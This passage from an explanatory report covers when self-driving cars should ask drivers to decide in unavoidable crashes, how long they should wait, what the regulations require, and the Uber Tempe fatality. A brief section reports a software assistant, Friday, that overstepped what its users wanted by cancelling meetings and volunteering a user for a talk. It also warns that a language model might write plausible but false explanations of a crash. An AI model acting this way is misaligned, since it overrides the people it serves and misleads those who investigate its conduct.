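Ju and Kim worry that Level 3 drivers will delay taking over to avoid liability. They recommend telling drivers when their own safety is at risk, perhaps with a sound that seems to approach. They recommend against announcing the car's plan when the driver is safe.

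Warning someone about a real danger is not manipulative in itself, but staying silent when only other people are in danger is a problem because it withholds the fact that matters most to an ethical choice. A message designed to frighten drivers into taking over could also get pedestrians killed, while moving the responsibility from the carmaker to the driver. In the cliff version, the pedestrians were safe unless the driver intervened, and almost half of the participants intervened to hit them.

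A carmaker can guard against this by using the same kind of message no matter who is in danger. "Vehicle in your lane, braking" tells the driver what is happening without playing on her fear of death. The company can check its wording by asking whether it would be willing to explain it afterwards to both the driver and the pedestrian. Drivers may not want much more than an alert. In an earlier study cited by Ju and Kim, 94 per cent wanted the car to alert them to an emergency, but only 64 per cent wanted it to ask them to approve its decision or take over.

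### Afterwards

After a crash, the driver, anyone who was hurt and their families will want to know why the car acted as it did. The most useful explanation compares what the car did with what it could have done, such as why it stayed in its lane when it could have swerved. The explanation should rely only on what the car had detected at the time, because a pedestrian hidden behind a van did not affect the decision. It should also state which rule or weight determined the choice and who is responsible for that rule or weight.

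The driver will want to know whether she could have prevented the harm, and often she could not have. An injured pedestrian will want to know whether the driver had changed the car's setting and how to challenge the company's account. Both should hear this from a person who can answer questions.

A language model that writes the explanation after the crash may give sensible reasons that had nothing to do with the manoeuvre. Feng warns that plausible wording can change people's confidence in a car without changing how well it drives, and that a good conversation after a failure could restore their acceptance of the car before anyone has fixed the fault. The explanation therefore has to come from data the car stored at the time of the manoeuvre.

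For research on these systems, Feng recommends recording conditions on the road and in the cabin, the car's actions, the timing of responses and the outcome. The data should also include the policy that selected each message and the occasions when it selected silence. Otherwise, messages might appear to work only because the car sent them in easier situations. An investigation into an ethical choice would need some further details:

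- the manoeuvres the car considered, the harm it expected from each, and when each became impossible
- the ethics setting in force, who chose it and when
- the exact content of any message, and when it began and ended
- the driver's first look at the road, first touch of the controls and any answer, as separate entries
- when the car stopped waiting, and what it did in the meantime.

The car should log the driver's first touch as a separate entry because, as in Moran's experiment, it may come before she has chosen. It should never log silence as consent, and it should log whether she had enough time to answer. Since all this requires a camera pointed at the driver, the car should overwrite the recording continuously and keep it only after a crash or a near miss.

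After a crash, the driver may want to change her setting, and the carmaker may want to change its rule. One outcome is weak evidence for either change, because a manoeuvre with a 10 per cent risk of death will sometimes kill someone even if it was the best one available.

### The oncoming-car case from set-up to inquiry

Suppose the driver in the oncoming-car case has a dial that runs from impartial to altruist. For simplicity, count only the driver and the pedestrian, and assume the head-on collision has a 50 per cent chance of killing her and swerving onto the pavement has a 40 per cent chance of killing him. At the impartial setting, the car swerves. If she gave her own life a weight below 0.44, it would stay in its lane. But if the risks were 10 per cent for her and 60 per cent for him, the car would stay in its lane at every setting, so her choice would make no difference.

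On the day of the crash, the driver's brother is in the passenger seat. She has chosen an altruist setting, but he does not want the extra risk, so the car returns to the impartial setting before they leave.

Both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h and are 40 metres apart when the other one crosses the line. To give the driver 7 seconds to look around before that moment, the car would have to send a monitoring request when the vehicles were about 230 metres apart. The other driver would probably not have started to drift yet, so the car could base the request only on the type of road, which would mean asking its own driver to watch for much of the trip.

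Two seconds before the other vehicle crosses the line, its drift is visible and the vehicles are 96 metres apart. If the car slows gently at 3 m/s² from this point and brakes fully once the other vehicle crosses, the impact comes 3.0 seconds after the crossing instead of 2.0. This gives the other driver an extra second to steer back, and the car doesn't have to ask its own driver anything. If the drift is harmless, slowing early adds a few seconds to the trip.

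When the vehicle crosses the line, the car sounds a short alert and brakes. In Pipkorn and colleagues' test-track experiment, drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to put a hand on the wheel, which here would be 0.3 seconds before the impact. The driver could not give a considered answer to a question about the pedestrian in that time, so the car should not ask. If she touches the wheel just before the crash, the record should show that she had no real chance to choose, and the carmaker, rather than the driver, should explain the manoeuvre to whoever was hurt.

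## How long the car should wait for an answer

In the oncoming-car case, the crash comes before the driver can give a considered answer, so asking her doesn't help. But a car that slides on ice or loses its brakes on a long hill may have five or ten seconds, and its driver may know something that its sensors cannot detect. If the car asks her, it needs a deadline, because each extra second gives her a better chance to answer but can also make the outcome worse.

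### Acting unless someone objects

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ten ways of dividing decisions between a human and a computer. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion and then acts. Some aircraft handle a loss of cabin pressure this way. The system warns the crew and starts a countdown. If they do nothing, it turns the aircraft off its course and descends rapidly.

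A car with a waiting deadline works at level 6. Level 5 would be dangerous in an emergency, because the car would not manoeuvre if the driver said nothing.

Level 6 conflicts with the principle of human-centred automation, which gives the human final authority over the machine. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that safety sometimes requires the machine to take authority without being told to. In one of their examples, a driver does not notice that the vehicle in front is braking hard. A warning prevents the crash only if the computer detects both the danger and the driver's failure to brake, and the driver then responds in time. Automatic braking needs only the two detections. Suppose, with invented figures, that the computer detects the danger 95 per cent of the time and the driver's inaction 99 per cent of the time, and that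 70 per cent of drivers respond to a warning in time. Warnings would then prevent 66 per cent of these crashes, and automatic braking would prevent 94 per cent.

When the road is safe, automatic braking is also the more harmful mistake, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. Collecting data for longer would reduce such mistakes but leave the driver less time, as it would when the car is predicting a no-win scenario.

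Braking is clearly right in this example, whereas no manoeuvre is clearly right in a no-win scenario. The argument therefore shows that the car must be ready to act without an answer, but not that it would choose better than the driver.

A short veto period can also turn human approval into a formality. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from a committee of experts on military robots, reject such periods for weapons because they reinforce automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's solution without looking for contrary evidence. The guidelines cite an experiment by Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. Drivers in a hurry may behave similarly, like the participant in Zhang and colleagues' study who pressed what he or she heard.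 If a driver always agrees with the car, her answers cannot reduce harm, so the car has no reason to wait for them.

### An office assistant that waited too long

Systems with "adjustable autonomy" vary how much they decide for themselves and pass some decisions to people. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (first published in 2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe one that their research group at the University of Southern California used for over six months. Each member had a software assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers. Before a meeting, Friday had to either decide for itself whether its user would arrive on time or ask her.

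An early version of Friday learned from examples when to ask its user, but then waited indefinitely for an answer while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. When one user did not reply in time, his Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

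The time limit failed because it did not account for how good Friday's decision would be when time ran out. The researchers replaced it with a method that compares the expected value of whole sequences of actions, such as asking, postponing the meeting, asking again and then deciding. This method accounts for how good each party's decisions are, how soon the user is likely to answer, and how much harm the delay does.

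The best plan depends heavily on the circumstances. Scerri and colleagues calculated the value of three plans, on an arbitrary scale, for a case where a small meeting was coming up and the user was in her office, where she took five minutes on average to reply. Deciding at once scored 14.8, asking her first with a well-chosen time limit scored 41.9, and waiting for her indefinitely scored −277. When the meeting was large and the user was away from the department and much slower to reply, asking with a time limit scored no higher than deciding at once.

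The new version never repeated the earlier mistakes, which is encouraging. But the group made these decisions every day and could see when Friday was wrong, whereas a carmaker would have to set the same quantities for an emergency most of its cars will never face.

### Deriving the deadline

The deadline depends on three quantities. The answer rate, h(t), is the rate at which drivers answer if they are still silent after t seconds. If it is 0.4 per second, about 4 per cent of the silent drivers will answer in the next tenth of a second. The gain, G, is the expected reduction in harm if the car follows the driver's choice instead of its own. The harm rate, c′(t), is the harm that each further second of waiting adds.

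Suppose the car has waited t seconds and considers waiting for another short interval, dt. The delay adds c′(t)·dt of harm. The driver answers during the interval with probability h(t)·dt, and her answer reduces the expected harm by G. Waiting therefore pays while

h(t) · G > c′(t).

If G is zero or negative, the car should not wait at all.

The same rule follows from an equation that Scerri and colleagues give for asking someone until time T and then acting. Let H₀ be the expected harm if the car acts at once, c(t) the total harm added by waiting t seconds, f(t) the probability density of an answer at time t, and S(T) the share of drivers still silent at T. The expected harm with a deadline of T is

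H(T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t)·[H₀ − G + c(t)] dt + S(T)·[H₀ + c(T)].

The integral covers drivers who answer in time, and the last term covers those who do not. Since h(t) is f(t)/S(t), differentiating gives

dH/dT = S(T)·[c′(T) − h(T)·G].

Expected harm falls as the deadline gets later for as long as h·G is greater than c′, and rises once it is smaller.

In a version of the earlier mountain-road case, the brakes have lost most of their force. The car can scrape along the rock face or steer into the field, and the driver may know that the field hides a ditch. Suppose h is 0.4 per second and her choice prevents 0.05 deaths on average, or 50 in every 1,000 emergencies in which drivers answer. Waiting adds 0.01 deaths per second for the first 3 seconds. After that, each second adds 0.08 because the car is running out of field and has to turn more sharply.

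Waiting saves 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 deaths per second. This is more than 0.01 but less than 0.08, so the deadline is 3 seconds, by which time 70 per cent of drivers have answered. The table shows the results for other deadlines.

| Deadline | Drivers who have answered | Deaths avoided per 1,000 emergencies, compared with acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s (act at once) | 0% | 0 |
| 2 s | 55% | 14 |
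| 3 s | 70% | 17 |
| 4 s | 80% | 3 |
| 5 s | 86% | −7 |

Setting the deadline one second too early loses about 4 of the 17 lives, but setting it one second too late loses about 15. A designer who is unsure when the field ends should therefore set the deadline early.

In this example, the car should ask only if G, the average number of deaths the driver's choice would prevent, is above 0.025. If G were 0.02, each second of waiting would prevent 0.008 deaths on average but cause 0.01, so the car should act at once.

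If h, G and c′ all stayed the same, the car should either act at once or wait forever. Scerri and colleagues similarly conclude that their assistants should leave a decision with the user indefinitely if the user's chance of replying stays constant and the costs of delay do not accelerate. A deadline therefore makes sense only if conditions change. On the road, the change is usually the loss of a manoeuvre, so the deadline will often be the last moment when the car can still carry out the best option.

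The car's own choice may also improve while it waits, for instance if its sensors get a clearer view of the field. In the equation used by Scerri and colleagues, the rate of this improvement counts in favour of waiting, even if the driver never answers.

### Slow starts and frozen drivers

A constant answer rate overestimates how soon a driver who has been reading will answer, because she cannot answer in the first moments after the request. Suppose nobody answers during the first second, and drivers then answer at 0.4 per second. With the other figures unchanged, a 3-second deadline saves only 4 lives per 1,000 emergencies. If nobody answers during the first 1.5 seconds, the same deadline causes 4 additional deaths per 1,000. In Pipkorn and colleagues' experiment, drivers took about 3 seconds on average just to look at the road, so under these assumptions the car should not ask such a driver.

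A slow start also means the car cannot apply the rule one moment at a time. At the instant of the request, h is zero, so a car following the rule would give up immediately, even when waiting would be better overall. The car has to add up the gains and losses over the whole period before it decides whether to ask.

Some drivers freeze and never answer. Suppose 30 per cent freeze and the rest answer at a rate of 0.4 per second from the start. The car cannot tell at first which kind of driver it has, but a driver who stays silent is increasingly likely to be frozen. After 2.1 seconds, half of the drivers who are still silent are frozen, so the average answer rate among them has fallen to 0.2 per second. At that rate, waiting saves 0.01 deaths per second and adds the same number, so the deadline moves from 3 seconds to 2.1.

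Repeating the question more loudly would help only if it made silent drivers answer sooner. If it just frightened them, it would use up time and might produce answers worse than no answer.

### Four policies

A car that acts at once loses whatever the driver could have added. Acting at once is still the right policy in most city emergencies, and it has the advantage that nobody can later say the driver had a choice. It can be right even when the car's judgement is poor. As Scerri and colleagues increased the penalty for keeping co-workers waiting, Friday eventually asked less often, even though its own decisions were unreliable, because waiting for a slow reply was too risky.

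With a fixed deadline, drivers know what to expect and investigators can easily check whether the car kept to it. But a fixed deadline has the same weakness as Friday's five-minute limit, since three seconds may be too long at one speed and unnecessarily short at another. A better rule would end the wait a fixed margin before the car loses its best manoeuvre, so the number of seconds would vary.

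The car gains time if it brakes while asking the driver. In the earlier motorway example, full braking delays the last chance to swerve from about 1.4 seconds to 2.5 seconds. If the weakened brakes on the mountain road gained one second, the car could wait 4 seconds without the extra harm that so long a delay would otherwise cause. Eighty per cent of drivers would then answer, and the policy would save 20 lives per 1,000 emergencies instead of 17, not counting the benefit of a slower crash.

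Friday could similarly gain time by postponing a meeting, but this would annoy the other attendees. Scerri and colleagues found that postponing was most useful when the user's chance of replying was neither very low nor very high, because an unresponsive user would not reply even with more time and a quick one did not need it. Braking, by contrast, usually reduces harm even if the driver never answers, unless a vehicle is close behind or the car needs the tyres' grip to swerve. For this reason, Feng recommends planning the message and the manoeuvre together, and comparing this approach with systems that plan them separately.

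Adapting the deadline to the driver helps most when drivers differ widely. Suppose half answer at a rate of 0.7 per second and half, absorbed in a film, at 0.1. The average rate at the start is still 0.4, but a 3-second deadline for everyone now saves only 9 lives per 1,000 emergencies, because waiting for the absorbed drivers does more harm than good. A car that could tell the two groups apart and asked only the quick drivers would save 16. If it put one driver in five in the wrong group, it would still save 11.

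### Adaptive time budgets

In the studies of ordinary takeovers reviewed by Liang and colleagues, the recommended time for the driver to take over ranges from 5 to 15 seconds. Many researchers use 7 seconds, but one study found this too long at 80 km/h and suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. In another study, older people preferred having 45 seconds rather than 15.

Liang and colleagues propose that the car should calculate the budget for each driver and situation:

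time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

The best-tested signs of a driver's takeover time are where she is looking and whether her hands and feet are ready. Heart rate and similar measurements are less reliable. The buffer allows for errors in the predicted takeover time and gives the driver time to manoeuvre after she takes over. It is often longer than the takeover. From the budgets earlier studies recommended, Liang and colleagues calculated an average buffer of 6.00 seconds and an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. One study compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below its chosen limit.

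This method works for problems the car can predict, such as the end of the motorway section where it can drive itself, because it can then choose when to issue the request. In a no-win scenario, the hazard determines how much time is available. The two averages add up to almost 9 seconds, twice the longest time available before hitting a fixed obstacle on a dry motorway. The car can still use the calculation to decide whether to ask. If the predicted takeover time alone is longer than the time left to choose a manoeuvre, it should act without asking.

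Liang and colleagues describe the relationship between time budget and outcome as an inverted U. With a very short budget, drivers overreact or crash. Outcomes improve as the budget grows because drivers have time to understand the road. Beyond some point, extra time adds little safety, and outcomes slowly get worse as the takeover becomes inefficient.

Nobody has yet measured this curve. Liang and colleagues inferred its general shape from earlier studies and suggest simulator experiments with time budgets from very short to excessively long. Their intended outcome also includes comfort, which hardly matters in a no-win scenario. The values in the mountain road table also rise and then fall, but much more steeply and for a different reason. Beyond 3 seconds the car loses its best option, and most of the benefit disappears within one second.

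Liang and colleagues also warn that too short a time budget may breach the carmaker's duty to give the driver a proper chance to take over. They add that if budgets are always generous, drivers may become complacent, and after a crash the company may argue that the driver was negligent. A waiting deadline could lead to the same argument, so the company should be able to show how it set the deadline and how many drivers could meet it.

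### Late and half-made inputs

Drivers will not always answer clearly before the deadline. Suppose the car starts to swerve right, and the driver pulls the wheel left a third of a second later. A 2-metre swerve at the limit of grip on a dry road takes about 0.7 seconds. If the car reverses its steering halfway through, it needs the remaining time to stop moving right. By the time it would have cleared the obstacle, it has moved only 1 metre, is still partly in the way, and has not begun to move left as the driver wanted.

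Inagaki and Sheridan describe two ways to handle a driver's input that the computer classifies as dangerous. With hard protection, the car ignores the input for a while. With soft protection, it makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can override it by using more force. They analyse a driver who starts to change lanes when a faster vehicle is approaching from behind. Hard protection prevents the most collisions, but if the computer is wrong about the situation, the driver cannot make a safe manoeuvre while the input is being ignored.

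Inagaki and colleagues tested such systems in a driving simulator, with a computer that made no mistakes. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people more easily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. A driver who has just been asked a question about her own safety would probably dislike hard protection even more.

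Soft protection is a poor solution during the swerve. Pulling hard on the wheel is evidence of a firm intention only if the driver is calm, and a frightened driver may pull hard without having chosen anything. Hard protection is probably better from the deadline until the end of the swerve, which lasts about a second, with soft protection before and after. The drawback is that the driver cannot correct a mistake by the car during that second. The car should also signal that it has decided, so that she does not fight the wheel without knowing why.

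A driver who touches the wheel just before the deadline may be about to choose or may be bracing for the crash. This half-made input makes an answer more likely, so it might be worth waiting a little longer. In the mountain-road example, each second after the deadline adds 0.08 expected deaths, and an answer prevents 0.05. Waiting is therefore justified only if the answer rate is above 1.6 per second, which means that drivers in this position answer within about 0.6 seconds on average, and few half-made inputs will meet that condition.

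The car can avoid some of these conflicts by letting the driver choose a manoeuvre without taking control. She could indicate "left" while the car keeps steering, so she would not have to take over in the middle of a swerve. But in many cars, turning the wheel or pressing the brake switches the automation off. A driver who meant only to answer the question could then end up steering a car that is already moving sideways. A carmaker that wants drivers to answer with the steering wheel has to disable this switch-off while the car is waiting for an answer.

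### The gain as a moral judgement

The answer rate and what is lost by waiting depend partly on measurable facts, but the gain, G, depends on what counts as harm and whose harm counts. Suppose the car gives each manoeuvre a harm score and picks the lowest. A driver with the same information can do no better than the car by that score, so G is at most zero. To justify a wait, the carmaker must believe either that the driver knows something the car does not, or that a different standard should apply to her choice than to the car's.

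The sign of G can depend on the standard used to score harm. In the oncoming-car case, the driver has a 50 per cent risk of death if the car stays in its lane, and the pedestrian has a 40 per cent risk if it swerves. A car that counts both lives equally swerves. If the driver would choose to stay, G is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the car should not ask. But someone might give harm to a bystander one and a half times the weight, because the bystander was safe until the car swerved. Swerving then scores 0.6, and G for the same answer is 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1.

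Many answers within 2 seconds seem to be reflexes, so there is little reason to assume that the gain G is positive in a short emergency. G may grow as the driver looks around. If so, the car should give less weight to her first movement than to a later one.

The rule does not easily account for a driver's right to decide about her own life, because she has that right even if her choice does not reduce harm. A carmaker could include it by assigning a value to the answer itself. On the mountain road, each second of waiting adds 0.01 deaths and brings 0.4 answers, or one death for every 40 answers. If drivers' choices are no safer than the car's, waiting is justified only if respecting 40 of them is worth one added death. When the driver is alone in the car, she bears the added risk, so the carmaker could ask her before the trip whether she wants the car to wait.

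## What regulations require and what vehicles in use have done

Regulations set how long a Level 3 car must give its driver to take over before it stops, and the most detailed of them requires the car to act at once when a collision is imminent. Some vehicles in use have not acted at once. In a fatal crash in 2018, the software delayed its response for one second after recognising the emergency.

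### Ten seconds before the car stops

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer the car within its lane and control its speed while the driver does something else. According to United Nations treaty records, the regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h. The systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

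When the driver must take over, the system issues a takeover request with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops at once. Within 4 seconds, the warning must become stronger and include a vibration. The car keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down, but it should not normally stop. If the driver still has not responded, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, no sooner than 10 seconds after the request started.

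These 10 seconds set the earliest moment at which the car may start to stop, not a deadline by which it must. This gives the driver time to respond and protects the traffic behind from a car that stops without good reason. Ten seconds is generous for a simple takeover, since only about seven drivers in a thousand would need longer under the illustrative distribution of takeover times used earlier. It is less generous for a driver who also has to judge how fast other cars are moving, which took Lu's participants 20 seconds or more.

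At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during the 10-second wait. It then needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², the most it should aim for during a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the car knows in advance that it will need the driver, for example at a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before that point. At this speed, that means at least 524 metres or 19 seconds ahead. For an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.

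The regulation permits but does not require the car to start the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, such as a loss of braking, electrical power or tyre pressure. The car must still aim for a safe handover to the driver. If the brakes failed on a motorway, a carmaker could therefore set a deadline of 3 seconds, as in the mountain-road example, or have the car act without waiting.

### Imminent collisions

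The 10 seconds do not delay emergency action. The regulation defines a collision risk as imminent if the car cannot avoid the collision by braking at less than 5 m/s². In that case, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, which can include full braking, swerving or both.

This duty begins before the collision becomes unavoidable. Braking at 5 m/s² is only just enough to avoid a fixed obstacle when the time to collision is 3.6 seconds at 130 km/h, or 1.7 seconds at 60 km/h. On a dry road, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² can still stop if it starts braking at least 2.3 or 1.0 seconds before the collision, respectively. A car that follows the regulation will therefore avoid a fixed obstacle unless it detects the obstacle too late to stop. If that happens, it must brake immediately, so it could ask the driver a question only while braking.

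The regulation restricts swerving much more than braking. To cross a lane marking in an emergency, the car must have enough information about what is in front, beside and behind it. Swerving must be at least as safe as braking for both the occupants and other road users. The car must not hit another vehicle or person in its new path, or force another driver to brake harder than they can manage.

Together, these conditions amount to a rule for no-win scenarios, although they are not written as one. With the risks assumed earlier for the oncoming-car case, a car that counted both lives equally would swerve, but Regulation 157 would require it to brake in its lane because swerving would mean hitting the pedestrian.

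Lane keeping systems do not operate on roads like that one, but wrong-way drivers sometimes get onto motorways. The regulation covers this situation and requires the car to try to reduce the effects of a collision. If another vehicle is in the next lane, the car has to stay in its lane and crash head-on at whatever speed remains, which is close to a policy of only braking.

The regulation also separates collisions that the car must prevent from those it must only try to make less severe. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if

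time to collision > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v_rel is the difference in speed. The time is measured when the other vehicle's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The first term is the familiar limit for stopping in time, here with braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds presumably allow for the system's reaction. If the car is 30 km/h faster, the threshold is 1.04 seconds. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. With less warning than this, the car must still try to minimise the risk, but the regulation accepts that it may not avoid the collision.

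During the emergency, the car may keep the automation on until the danger has passed, even if the driver tries to switch it off. It may also weaken or ignore steering that would create an imminent collision risk, which are the soft and hard protection that Inagaki and Sheridan describe. If a driver responded to an oncoming vehicle by steering towards someone else, the car could legally ignore her steering. These provisions are hard to reconcile with the regulation's introduction, which states that the driver can override the system at any time.

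### Whether the driver can take over

Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the driver is in her seat, belted and available to drive. The car must treat her as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs that she is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it finds her unavailable, it warns her, and if she does not react within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

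Because these periods run one after another, a car whose driver falls asleep just after giving the required signs could take 30 seconds to detect it, warn her for 15 and then wait 10 more before it starts to stop. It would have driven for 55 seconds, or almost 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, with nobody able to take over. This is acceptable as long as the system can cope alone, but if a no-win scenario arose during that time, the car would have no one to ask.

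China is introducing a similar requirement. 蔺 (2026) reports in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* that its industry ministry published the mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 on 4 August 2026 and plans to apply it from 1 July 2027. The standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems but not automated parking. Level 3 systems must monitor the driver's ability to take over. All systems must drive at least as safely as a qualified, attentive driver. The standard also specifies when and how they must carry out a minimal risk strategy.

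Monitoring the driver would help a car decide whether to wait for an answer. A camera can show that her eyes are closed or that she is holding a laptop, and the car can then act without asking. Detecting whether she understands the scene is much harder. Regulation 157 partly reflects this difference by setting a separate test of attentiveness for a driver who is taking over. She passes if she is looking mainly at the road ahead or in the mirrors, or if her head movements are directed mainly at the driving. Someone who has just looked up from a book could pass this test within a second and still not know that a motorcycle is beside her.

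### The global rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for systems that handle the whole driving task, from Level 3 to Level 5. As Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, UN Regulation 185 will be binding in places such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea, where authorities approve vehicles before sale. UN Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which must each decide whether to put it into national law.

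Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent governments the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, it will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported instead that the rules would probably take effect in about a month.

The new rules rely less on fixed numbers than Regulation 157 does. A manufacturer must present a safety case, a documented argument backed by simulations and tests, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This approach suits a waiting deadline that varies with speed and with the driver, because the manufacturer can justify its method for setting the deadline. However, it also makes checking whether a particular wait was too long harder for outsiders.

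None of the requirements that Sandhu and colleagues list ranks one possible victim above another. Comparing the car with a careful driver does not help much, because there is no agreement on what such a driver would do when harm is unavoidable, and real drivers with 2 seconds to react seem to act largely by reflex. Who counts as a road user is also unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) includes a report of a May meeting at which the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the discussion.

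The rules use the term "fallback user" for the person who must be ready to take over. If a handover fails, the car should bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new term for the result of a minimal risk manoeuvre. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes in October 2026 to clarify how this works, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

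Under these proposals, the car would end the handover and go to its fallback if time ran out and the user was not suitably engaged. If there was too little time for a handover from the start, the car would go straight to the fallback. By the same reasoning, a car should not ask a driver who cannot answer in time. A user would no longer have to touch the wheel to count as suitably engaged, but she would have to be in a position to operate the controls, be looking at the relevant parts of the scene and have responded appropriately.

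Another proposal states that an advance notice to get ready does not start a handover. The adopted text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover starts, and without a starting point nobody can check whether a driver had enough time. Under the proposal, a car could send a monitoring request like the one in Lu's pedestrian-crossing experiment without using up any of the driver's takeover time.

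Investigators will also need a record of the wait. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a late amendment to the global technical regulation under which recorded images cover the 7 seconds before an event and the 7 seconds after it. That covers almost any emergency in a city. But if a car issued a takeover request 10 seconds before a crash, the images would not show what the driver was doing when she received it, so the car's log of the request would need to be precise.

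### How automatic emergency braking times its intervention

Many ordinary cars already wait briefly for a human and then act. Forward collision warning alerts the driver to a likely crash, and if she neither brakes nor steers away, automatic emergency braking applies the brakes. The designer has to leave the driver enough time to react between the warning and the braking.

At 70 km/h, a car can only just stop in time when the time to collision is 1.2 seconds. It should start braking slightly earlier because the brakes need a moment to reach full force. The warning has to come earlier still, by roughly the driver's reaction time. If the driver needs 1.1 seconds to react, the warning should come at least 2.3 seconds before impact.

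The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published figures for one such system in its report on the Tempe crash. Volvo simulated how its standard City Safety system would have responded to the pedestrian who died. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before, close to the times calculated here. The driver would have had 1.1 seconds to respond before it braked, about the average takeover time in the carmakers' data that Liang and colleagues analysed.

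Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the driver did nothing. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. It could avoid her without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. The results may be somewhat optimistic, since the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the system's pedestrian function was designed for speeds up to 69 km/h, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach.

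Braking at the first warning, 2.5 seconds before impact, would protect the pedestrian better if the warning was correct, but a warning that early may well be false. The pedestrian could stop, or the driver could already be about to steer. Waiting 1.1 seconds resolves many of these cases with little added risk, because the car can still brake in time. The system also avoids most of the ethical difficulty because it only slows the car and never chooses whom to hit.

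### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator at the wheel was supposed to watch the road and intervene in an emergency, but she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. The table shows the sequence recorded by the NTSB.

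| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2–2.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 s | The software plans a path around her |
| 1.2 s | That path is no longer possible; the software recognises an emergency and begins a one-second hold, without alerting the operator |
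| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | The hold ends; an alert sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 63 km/h |
| 0.7 s after | The operator brakes |

Uber called the hold "action suppression". During the hold, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take control. Uber told the NTSB that it added the hold because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently.

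This wait was almost the same length as Volvo's, but it came at a worse moment. Volvo's 1.1 seconds would have passed while the car could still brake in time. Uber's software declared an emergency and began its wait only when avoiding the collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than a set limit, so by then it could no longer prevent the crash within its own limits. If the crash still seemed unavoidable after the wait, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

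The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the hold raised the impact speed. When the hold began, the car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road. If it had braked that hard at once, allowing a quarter of a second for the brakes to respond, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 27 km/h instead of 63. She might also have walked half a metre further by then.

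Removing the hold alone would not have achieved this, because the software would still have judged the collision unavoidable and slowed the car only gently. Even if Uber had allowed the software to brake hard for an unavoidable collision, its braking limits would have kept the car from slowing below about 56 km/h before impact. The hold contributed to the harm by using up the last second in which hard braking could have made a large difference. The braking limits and the decision not to brake hard for an unavoidable collision also contributed.

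A longer delay came before the emergency. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Correct tracking would have given the car several seconds to slow down, and the emergency in which it paused would not have happened.

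The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and for cutting the crew from two people to one. The operator had spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. A system that relied on her to intervene without alerting her had very little chance of getting a response. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late even for the fastest average takeover time in Liang and colleagues' review, 0.69 seconds.

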